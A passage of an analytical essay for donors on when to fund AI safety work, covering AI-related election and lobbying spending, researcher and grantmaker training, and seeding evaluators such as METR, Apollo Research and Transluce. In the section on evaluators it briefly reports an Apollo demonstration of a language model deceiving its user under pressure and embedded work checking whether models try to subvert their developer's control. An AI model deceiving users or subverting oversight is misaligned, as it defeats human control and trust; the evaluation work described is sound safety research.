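| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
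| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, by opposing his rival | $600,000 | Won |

Smaller groups also spent money. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat after calling for a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on El-Sayed's opponent.

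It is hard to credit either network's money with much of this, because Democrats did well across the country and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans. Win rates are even less informative, because a group can raise its rate by backing people who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

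It ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, which gives it a head start for 2028 even before its donors give more.

### Lobbying in 2025

Eleven large technology companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, but that total covers tax, antitrust and every other subject they lobbied on, as well as AI. Each company's quarterly filing lists the subjects but gives only a single total for spending. Advocates for AI safety often contrast the industry's more than $100 million with the $310,000 spent that year by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the main safety groups that lobby. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* describes disclosures in which Meta alone reported $6.5 million, which also isn't divided by subject.

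OpenAI is a better comparison because nearly all its lobbying concerns AI. It spent $2.99 million in 2025, about ten times as much as the Action Fund. Other safety organizations also lobby, so the true ratio of industry to safety spending is probably much smaller than the 340 to 1 in the popular comparison, though industry still spends far more.

The growth in AI companies' lobbying is clearer than the ratio. OpenAI's lobbying spending grew more than elevenfold in two years, from $260,000 in 2023. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, spent $4.95 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times its 2024 total.

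### Does influence become more expensive?

These trends underlie an argument for spending on politics now. While AI was a minor subject, a few well-informed people could get meetings with congressional staff and shape their views. As it becomes a leading issue, more groups compete for the same meetings, parties settle on positions their members are reluctant to abandon, and opponents spend more money. The same amount of influence therefore costs more every year.

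In a simple model, each side's influence is proportional to its share of total spending. Suppose safety groups spend $1 million and their opponents spend $10 million. An extra $100,000 for the safety groups raises their share by 0.8 percentage points. If the opponents later spend $30 million, the same gain costs about $265,000. A donor who expected that increase within a year would need a 165% return to make waiting worthwhile.

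The model assumes that money reliably buys influence, but research on elections gives reason to doubt this. In a 1994 paper, the economist Steven Levitt compared congressional candidates who had faced each other more than once, which holds candidate quality roughly constant. He estimated that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, bought less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in general elections was zero.

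Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. The crypto industry's results fit that pattern. White found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million the industry spent in competitive primaries backed winners, while Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races. Even in a primary, though, $15 million was not enough for Bores to win.

Money can also influence politicians without changing votes. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told only some of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. Politicians may also avoid offending a group that could spend millions against them. White argues that much of Fairshake's power comes from that fear and that its losses in November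 weakened that power.

Public attention may make influence cheaper for the safety side. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business lobbies are strongest on subjects that voters ignore, and voters no longer ignore AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. In South Carolina, the industry's money became a liability for Darline Graham when her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Politicians who already want to act need less persuading, though they may need more help with the details.

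But voters who dislike data centers do not necessarily want tests for dangerous capabilities, and the parties are moving apart on data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes scores that Newsweek gave members of Congress, from 1 for a skeptic to 5 for a booster. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Members' records on AI as a whole were more mixed. If the parties divide on AI safety in the same way, Republican support will become harder to win, and the veto makes that support essential until 2029. Relationships with Republicans will therefore probably become more expensive to build faster than other kinds of influence.

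### Laws that change again

The case for hurrying also depends on how long policy wins last. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that required developers to report safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, then postponed its start.

Statutes usually last longer than executive orders. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff examined more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Narrow approval made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later, mainly because people stopped paying attention to the question once it was settled. That supports acting before a law passes. AI policies may be less durable, because AI changes so quickly that lawmakers will have reasons to revisit them.

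The European Union has already postponed deadlines in its AI Act, which places duties such as risk management and human oversight on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit decisions. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A donor who had treated August 2026 as the last chance to influence how companies would comply would have been wrong by sixteen months. Some employee money may now arrive in time to influence compliance.

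But the postponement was also a defeat for people who wanted the duties in force. The process that gave them more time to prepare also let their opponents weaken what they had already won. Like the repeated attempts at preemption, the postponement supports funding groups that will still exist in three years more than it supports spending heavily before any one date.

### The Center for AI Policy

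Donors have let at least one AI policy group close. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy organization that argued openly for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI, shut down in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had drafted a licensing system for advanced models and smaller bills on cybersecurity and whistleblowers. In about two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and ran eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers.

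People connected with the center disagree about why. Its staff thought that funders held advocacy to a higher standard than research, partly because funders feared that a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. The staff estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding. Others familiar with its fundraising put more weight on the center's mistakes. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early on.

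Its effect on policy is also uncertain. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, and it endorsed about a dozen other bills, but none of that proves it changed a law. The center expected most of its value to come later, from relationships it could use at a critical moment. It closed the year before cyberattacks and an election put AI safety high on Congress's agenda. A successor could reuse its drafts, which the staff collected before they left, but would have to build its own relationships.

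This shows what a gap in funding can destroy, though the funders may have been right to refuse. A badly run group can waste a good opportunity, and its mistakes do more harm during a policy window. If an advocacy group with good access to Congress would otherwise close in spring 2027, bridge funding to keep it running until a larger donor takes over might cost only six to twelve months of its budget. Before paying, an early donor should ask the larger funders why they said no.

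## Can researchers and grantmakers be trained quickly once money is plentiful?

A policy group that survives until 2028 will still need people to hire, as will everyone else who receives the new money. Someone who first hears about AI safety today could finish an introductory course next month, but would probably need about four years to become a researcher who can supervise others. Donors can shorten some parts of that path much more than others.

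### From first interest to independent work

Newcomers often begin with a short course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, has taught more than 10,000 people. Its usual starting course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks, and is free to students. Such courses are cheap to run; an earlier one cost about £440 a student in 2022.

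The next step is usually a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher mentors a newcomer through a research project. MATS runs the largest. Its next program starts on January 19, 2027 and lasts 12 weeks, but applications closed on September 6, four and a half months before the start. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power for AI experiments, housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows in the winter program can get up to twice as much computing power. When Ryan Kidd of MATS was raising money for the 2026 programs, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which is less than the stipend and computing power alone cost now.

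Fellows can then apply to continue for 6 to 12 months on a stipend of $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants succeed. The next stage is a first job. How long someone must work before supervising others varies a lot, and the two years in the table is an assumption.

| Stage | Time | Cost to the funder | What more money can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 25 hours, over 5 days or 5 weeks | About £440 a student in 2022 | Nearly everything |
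| Selection for a fellowship | About 4½ months | Staff time | The wait, through more frequent intakes |
| Fellowship | 12 weeks | $43,200 in stipend and compute, plus living costs | Number of places, if there are mentors |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months | $46,000 to $92,000 in stipend, plus compute | Number of places, if there are mentors |
| First job, until able to mentor | About 2 years | A researcher's salary | Very little |
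| Doctorate, for comparison | 5 to 6 years in the US | Often several hundred thousand dollars | Very little |

The fellowship route takes three to four years, not counting rejections and gaps between stages. A doctorate takes longer, and it also starts later because most US universities close applications around December for the following autumn. If a donor first has money to give in summer 2027, a new student could not start until autumn 2028 and would finish in 2033 or 2034.

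### Places and mentors

Donors can add fellowship places within months. In 2026 MATS went from two programs a year to three. On the policy side, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* counts a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships. Applicants are also plentiful. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers. Weronika Żurek, cited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people across the whole field will finish research fellowships in 2026.

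Supervisors are much harder to add. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that organizations lacked senior people to supervise juniors even when they had money to hire. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. Organizations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, so many promising juniors never get a job where they would learn to work independently.

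Money can help mentors get a little more done. MATS pays research managers to help fellows plan and finish their projects, and in the winter 2023–24 program the median mentor reported accomplishing 10% more because of this support. That is useful, but far too little for the same mentors to take on twice as many fellows.

Judgment takes even longer to build. Employers most wanted research taste, which is the ability to pick a promising question and drop a bad one without being told, and they found it the hardest skill to teach. Researchers mostly learn it by finishing projects and seeing which ones mattered. The people MATS interviewed said that a three-month project was often too short even to show whether someone could work independently. Some suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Such trials would help employers find people who already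 have good judgment, but would not train more of them.

Policy work has a similar constraint. Many technically strong candidates do not know how agencies and congressional offices work, and the interviewees thought the only way to learn was to work in or alongside government. More funding does not shorten a placement in a congressional office.

Donors can avoid part of the wait by recruiting people who are already senior in another field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Such recruits have already spent years learning how to choose research problems, though they still have to learn which problems matter in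 AI safety.

### What happened to past trainees

Training programs report that a large share of their alumni work in AI safety.

| Group | People counted | Follow-up | Share working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's 2022 course | 342 | About two years | 36%, up from 5% at the start |
| MATS, first four programs | 72 who answered a survey | About six months to two years | 78% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 36 | Within five months | 61% full-time |
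| MATS, everyone who finished before 2026 | Over 400 | Up to about five years | 75% |

The BlueDot figures are the most informative because staff also recorded what participants were doing before the course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* found that the number of participants working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123. Of the 105 who joined the field, 85 had already said they wanted to. BlueDot credited the course with most of the other 20, who had shown no such interest when they applied. If all 20 count, the course cost about £7,500 per additional researcher. That is very cheap, though this excludes participants' time and any later training.

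The 78% figure for MATS comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), a survey that only 46% of alumni answered. If none of the others worked on AI safety, the share for all alumni would be 36%. The true share is probably much closer to 78%, since the later count of all alumni gives 75%. But some alumni go on to work that safety donors would not choose to fund. MATS listed three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Two of them were helping to train new models at Anthropic.

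Of the 123 alumni who answered a later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping employers recognize good people. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound.

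### The missing comparison

None of these figures shows how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with the applicants it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field another way. Even alumni who would not have entered otherwise may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would have filled.

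Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected. Most programs score their applicants, and those just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in ability and motivation. If many more of the accepted group are working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the program probably made the difference. Much of the data is already public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.

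MATS has a suitable comparison group in the 63 people it put on a waiting list in summer 2026, after mentors had ranked them. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the program, so selection is imprecise enough for the comparison to be fair. But with 126 people accepted and 63 on the waiting list, a study of one intake could reliably detect a gap only if it were about 20 percentage points or more, so researchers would need to combine several intakes or programs. Some people on the list will join another fellowship, so the measured benefit of MATS would be smaller than the benefit of training in general.

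In replies to the audit, Kidd said that MATS aims to get strong people into the field faster and does not claim that all of them would have stayed out otherwise. Kidd also opposed admitting strong applicants at random, because picking slightly worse fellows would be a serious loss if advanced AI is only a few years away. That is a reasonable objection to a randomized trial, but comparing past fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission would not change who gets in. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail, but it has not published the results. An early donor could pay for an independent study of past applicants in early 2027 and have results before most of the employee gifts reach training programs.

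### The cost of one year's delay

Suppose a donor's money lets 100 experienced researchers start mentoring in January 2027, and none of them would mentor otherwise. Each mentor trains two people a year, roughly what MATS's ratio of 120 fellows to 100 mentors implies for someone who takes part twice a year. A fifth of trainees become mentors two years after they finish. No mentor quits, quality stays the same, and nobody else provides the money.

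| Year | Mentors, starting in 2027 | People trained | Mentors, starting in 2028 | People trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2029 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2030 | 140 | 280 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | | 880 | | 600 |

Waiting a year would reduce the number of people trained by the end of 2030 by 280, almost a third. The donor would still have the roughly $12 million the fellowships would have cost, plus any investment growth, but could not use it to catch up because there would still be only 100 mentors in 2028.

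Most of the loss is the 200 people whom nobody trained in 2027. If only a tenth of trainees became mentors, the loss would be 240, and if two-fifths did, it would be 360. Compounding matters more later, and by 2035 the year's delay would mean 872 fewer people. The model's long-run growth rate is about 25% a year, the same rate that MATS's figures show for the supply of working researchers, so the assumptions are not wildly optimistic.

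But losing 280 trained people means losing fewer than 280 researchers. If 75% of them stay in AI safety, the loss is 210. If only a fifth of those 210 would have stayed out of the field without the program, which is close to BlueDot's ratio, the loss is 42, plus some lost time for the others.

The most important assumption is that a lack of money keeps the 100 researchers from mentoring. Kidd described MATS as "well-funded" by Coefficient Giving even while asking for donations to expand. If good mentors are already taking as many people as they can, an early gift to a fellowship adds no researchers, and the donor loses nothing by waiting. A shortage of mentors slows training but does not by itself make donating to it urgent. To add researchers, an early donor would need to find a senior researcher who would take two more people if someone paid for an assistant, or a promising junior researcher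 whose extension would otherwise end.

### Grantmakers

Donors will also need people to direct the new money. Grantmakers look for projects, judge the people behind them and decide how much to give. Many also persuade people to start new projects.

Jake Mendel joined Coefficient Giving's technical safety team in late 2024. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), he wrote that the team had given $40 million in 2024 and would give over $140 million in 2025. It had tripled its headcount over the previous year and had three people investigating grants, so each was responsible for about $47 million. The team thought impact per dollar had "stayed about the same".

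By Mendel's account, the team gave out an extra $100 million with its new staff, without funding worse projects. This suggests that it had been short of people rather than money or good projects. But he was writing to recruit grantmakers, and the team was judging its own grants, many of them less than a year old. The field was also growing, so there may have been more good projects to fund as the team grew.

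In an earlier comment, Mendel's colleague Peter Favaloro, who was then setting up the technical team, agreed that having too few grantmakers had limited its giving. But he said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Mendel answers that grantmakers help create such projects. For example, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for compute. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something larger, and they went on to found Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high otherwise.

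Coefficient Giving has since expanded its grantmaking much faster than it could have just by hiring. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It now makes larger grants, and a typical one needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. So part of the shortage came from the organization's own procedures, which it could change in months. It still calls staff time the main limit on its impact.

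*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. Expected 2026 giving per staff member is about $14 million at Coefficient Giving, $27 million at Longview and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation. A small staff can give away a lot of money by making a few very large grants to well-known organizations, but it has much less time to find good little-known projects.

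If later donors add $2 billion a year to AI safety, they would need about 140 more staff if each handled as much money as Coefficient Giving's average for 2026, or about 40 grant investigators if they worked at the pace of its technical team in 2025. The second figure is closer to the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the field will need dozens more. That estimate is not independent either, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the review's author.

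No established program trains grantmakers, and most learn the necessary skills in earlier jobs. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel a job, it told him he was the only candidate still under consideration. It has resisted lowering its standards much because it expects weak hires to do lasting damage. The job itself seems quicker to learn. When Coefficient Giving was hiring more than ten staff in spring 2026, it said that most roles did not require deep technical expertise and that many grantmakers handled more than $50 million in their first year.

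A person with the right background who starts in early 2027 could therefore have at least six months of practice before the first large employee gifts reach organizations. But on the technical side, grantmakers and mentors come from the same small group. Mendel was doing theoretical research before he took the job, and each researcher who follows him leaves one fewer person to supervise fellows. Later donors will be able to offer grantmakers high salaries, but for the first few years they will mostly be hiring people away from each other and from research.

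### If machines do the research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. A student who starts an introductory course in January 2027 and joins a fellowship that autumn would finish an extension in the second half of 2028 and start supervising others in late 2030. By then AI may be better than a junior researcher at running experiments, and donors would have paid for skills that are no longer needed. Kidd expects advanced AI within a few years, in which case a training program started now would mostly come too late, however well it was run.

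Automation could also make early funding less urgent. If AI agents can do good safety research, later donors will be able to pay for computing time instead of waiting for people to be trained. MATS already budgets more for a fellow's compute than for their stipend.

In interviews with MATS, teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving toward agents that build whole features by themselves. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

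The organizations did not expect to need fewer people overall. Senior engineers got much more out of the AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted what the tools produced, and someone later had to rewrite it. Most of the technical organizations expected people who can invent new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Someone also has to judge whether an AI system's safety research is correct, which is harder when that system may be the one being studied.

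This evidence is thin, since it comes from 23 interviews, most of them about technical work, and the part about the future is opinion. The interviews are also a year old, and AI has improved a lot since then. The comparison of senior and junior staff is about writing software, which may be easier or harder to automate than judging a research program. It is also unclear how people will gain judgment if AI does the work they used to learn it from. With AI help, juniors may complete many more projects a year and learn faster, or they may finish them without understanding why they worked.

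Automation probably weakens the case for training people to run someone else's experiments, especially if they are only starting now. It weakens the case less for helping people who are a year from working independently or who are learning how government works. The stipend for a 12-month extension is about $92,000, slightly more than the combined stipends and compute for two new fellows. A donor who expects AI to do most routine research by 2029 should usually pay for the extension.

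## Which organizations must be founded early to be useful later?

Newly trained researchers need employers, and later donors will need organizations to fund. Anyone can register a nonprofit in a few weeks, but it takes much longer to build one that an AI company will let into its offices or that a foundation will trust with $20 million a year.

### What donors look for

A track record gives strangers a reason to trust an organization, and published work is the easiest part to check. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive the people using them. Within six months of its founding, it had prepared a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that showed a language model under pressure deceiving its user. By its first anniversary, it had received coverage from the BBC and Bloomberg and produced three papers on the inner workings of models (Apollo Research, 2024).

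A new organization needs time to build up clean accounts, because an auditor can only examine a year that has finished. A US charity founded in January 2027 does not have to file its first annual tax return until May 2028. Donors also ask whether an organization's founding team is still together, and the Center for AI Policy's was not.

Whether companies and officials trust an organization depends on what kind of organization it is. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can mislead, and who neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially.

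Large donors ask for track records mainly because checking a new group takes a lot of time. The OpenAI Foundation's two AI safety staff can't get to know hundreds of founders, but they can read published reports and call the officials who used them. Tax law also makes new groups harder to fund, because sponsors of donor-advised funds generally pay only recognized charities. A new group must either wait for recognition from the tax authorities, which often takes months, or find an existing charity to receive the money on its behalf.

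### The argument for seed funding

If later donors want track records, they will at first choose among organizations that already exist. Their options would then depend on which projects had received seed funding, the first money that lets a new project start and be tested. A donor with $300,000 could help start an organization that a foundation giving away billions later pays to expand.

MacKenzie Scott's giving offers some evidence for this. Scott became one of the world's richest people in 2019 and has given away money unusually fast with a small staff. In March 2024 her organization, Yield Giving, awarded $640 million to 361 nonprofits chosen from 6,353 applicants. Applicants needed an annual budget between $1 million and $5 million, so a group funded by a single seed grant could not apply.

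AI safety funders also make their largest grants to groups they know. Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that tracks trends in AI, lists a grant from Coefficient Giving for $8.5 million in April 2025 and another for $22.7 million in October 2026. The grants may cover different numbers of years, but few organizations founded in 2026 could have spent either sum well.

### METR and Apollo Research

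METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It began in 2022 as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, so it could start testing models before it had its own accounts and administration. OpenAI described the team's tests of GPT-4 in a report published with the model in March 2023. METR became a separate nonprofit that December.

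METR received its first large institutional funding in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of major donors housed at TED. It got about $17 million of a $38 million award shared with the research institute RAND (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). A year later, it was seeking about $15 million for 2026, or around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work (METR, 2025). METR now lists 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team.

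Apollo Research started in May 2023 with more money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 the following month. Apollo also raised about $339,000 through Manifund, most of it in its first months. When Manifund users questioned its cost per person, Apollo replied on the site's *Apollo Research* page that it had to pay for computing power, pensions, insurance, visas and an office, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support.

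AI companies gave both groups more access as the groups' work became better known. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo among the outside groups that had tested early versions of its o3 model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the group's access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risks across the industry.

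In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

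OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The other two assessors are Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

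So far, even evaluators with a track record face limits on this access. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the four assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

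### How long it took

The table includes Transluce because it is the youngest nonprofit of the three. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

| Organization | Work began | First published tests of a major company's unreleased model | Agreement to work inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022 | March 2023, about a year later or less | October 2026, after about 4 years |
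| Apollo Research | May 2023 | September 2024, 15 months later | November 2026, after 3½ years |
| Transluce | October 2024 | April 2025, 6 months later | November 2026, after 2 years |

All three groups did useful tests within about 15 months. Getting embedded in a company took two to four years, but the longer waits probably had more to do with the companies than with the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI announced all their agreements to embed outsiders within nine weeks, between mid-September and mid-November 2026. By then METR had been ready for some time, and Transluce was ready at two years old, so two years is a better estimate of the lead time than four.

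An evaluator that takes two years to become useful has three useful years in a five-year horizon, so it loses a third of them if it starts a year late. But the loss is smaller if publishing tests of new models matters as much as working inside a company, because an evaluator that starts in 2027 could still publish such tests by 2028.

These estimates are probably too optimistic, because they come only from groups that succeeded. The table omits groups that closed in their second year or that no company ever invited in. The founders also had advantages that most applicants lack. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and Transluce's co-founder Jacob Steinhardt was already a well-known professor at Berkeley.

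Organizations that depend on other people's trust have the strongest case for early funding. They include evaluators, groups that investigate AI accidents, and policy groups that hope to advise both parties in Congress. A laboratory led by an established scientist can start later because the scientist already has a reputation. Prizes, scholarships and funds that buy computing power for researchers can also start later, if someone competent runs them.

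Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, shows that a company can sometimes buy a track record instead of building one. Anthropic chose Accenture in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty was founded in 2014, so its reputation still took years to build, but the partnership gave Anthropic a large evaluator without help from seed donors. However, Accenture also helps clients deploy AI, which gives it commercial interests that a nonprofit evaluator need not have.

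### How often new nonprofits fail or grow

Most nonprofits never become large. William Foster and Gail Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, found that of the more than 200,000 nonprofits opened in the United States since 1970, only 144 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of those 144 got the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as the government, and organized themselves around that funder's needs.

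That rate is too pessimistic for AI safety. The 200,000 organizations include sports clubs and parent associations that never wanted to grow, and few of them worked in a field whose funding was about to double. An extra $2 billion a year could support a hundred organizations spending $20 million each.

Incubators, which help founders choose an idea, find a partner and raise their first money, report much better results. Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, has launched more than 50 charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare. In 2024 it estimated that about 40% matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the best charities in their fields. Another 40% were doing some good but fell short of that standard, or were too new to judge, and about 20% had closed or might close. Ambitious Impact made these estimates itself, and many of its charities are young. It also researches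 each idea before recruiting founders, and global health has far better evidence about what works than AI safety does.

Growth also takes time. An organization that starts on $300,000 a year and doubles its budget annually would need about six years to reach $20 million. METR grew faster and was looking for $15 million in its fifth year.

### What a seed donor can claim

Suppose a donor makes ten seed grants of $300,000, for a total of $3 million. Eight of the projects close, one survives but stays small, and one eventually spends $20 million a year from later donors. After three years at that size, it has spent $60 million, or $20 for every dollar of the donor's $3 million. This ratio could easily be mistaken for a twentyfold return.

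But later donors would have spent the $60 million elsewhere, so the seed donor can claim credit only for the extra good the money did at the new organization. If that organization achieves 20% more per dollar than the next-best use, the gain equals what another $12 million would have achieved at the next-best use.

Someone else might also have funded the same founders, or others with the same idea. Suppose there is an even chance that a similar organization would have started a year later. The seed donor then deserves one year's credit if it would have started and three years' credit if not, for an average of two years' credit, or $8 million.

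| What the seed donor counts | Value in later donors' money | Value per seed dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the organization spends in three years | $60 million | $20 |
| Only its 20% advantage over the next-best use | $12 million | $4 |
| The same, with an even chance of a rival a year later | $8 million | $2.70 |
| As above, but with a 10% advantage | $4 million | $1.30 |

Seed funding should be compared with giving the $3 million to an existing organization today. If new money roughly halves what an extra dollar achieves, a dollar given today achieves about as much as two given later. Seed funding therefore achieves more than that gift in the third row but less in the fourth. With an even chance of a rival, the new organization would have to be at least 15% better than whatever else later donors would fund.

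That threshold may be easy to meet. If later donors run out of good projects, their next-best option could be a weak organization or an account that pays out nothing for years, and the advantage could exceed 100%. If strong groups are already competing for their money, the advantage could be close to zero. The calculation also omits the work that all ten projects do before they close or grow, and what their founders would have achieved elsewhere.

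A short horizon weakens the case for seeding an organization that others will expand. If a donor cares only about the next five years, the organization might operate at full size for just one of them. At a 20% advantage, that year would be worth $4 million, or only $1.30 per seed dollar, even if no rival would have appeared. Such a donor would do better to fund projects that can do something important while they are small, as METR did when it tested GPT-4.

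Some of the organizations that early donors might seed would also not accept the new wealth. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, because it assesses those companies. An evaluator with the same policy would need other donors to fund its growth.

### Who pays for new projects in 2026

The average size of a grant gives a rough idea of which funders support new projects.

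| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 published | About $1.8 million | Varies widely |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | About $390,000 | Several months |
| Manifund | 234 | About $26,000 | Days to weeks |

A new group that needs $300,000 is asking for more than ten times Manifund's average grant and about a sixth of Coefficient Giving's. Grant sizes vary widely, and Coefficient Giving does make small grants, but early donors could fill the gap between these averages, either alone or by combining several smaller gifts.

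Manifund relies partly on regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets that person choose the projects. This is faster than deciding by committee, and one regrantor can back an idea that others dislike. But a single person's mistakes and friendships also matter more.

Several new programs opened in 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, has begun making fast grants to individuals and new projects, and expects to give about $4 million this year. Lightcone Commons hopes to distribute about $20 million in 2026. It plans four rounds a year and scheduled its first decisions for two months after applications closed. Surplus, an incubator run partly by Manifund, raised $1.5 million for its first group of software startups that aim to benefit the public. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published descriptions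 of projects it wants someone to start.

Good projects still often wait three to six months for a decision from other funders. Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead time, and a founder who can't afford to go unpaid may take another job. A large funder can move quickly for someone it badly wants, as Coefficient Giving did for Jacob Tsimerman, but an unknown founder can't expect that. An early donor who answers within two weeks may help such a founder as much by deciding quickly as by giving money.

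### Reasons to hold back

Peter Favaloro's search for projects suggested that founders may be scarcer than seed money. If only ten capable people want to start an organization this year, an eleventh seed grant will go to someone less capable. Good founders are also often people who would otherwise be supervising researchers.

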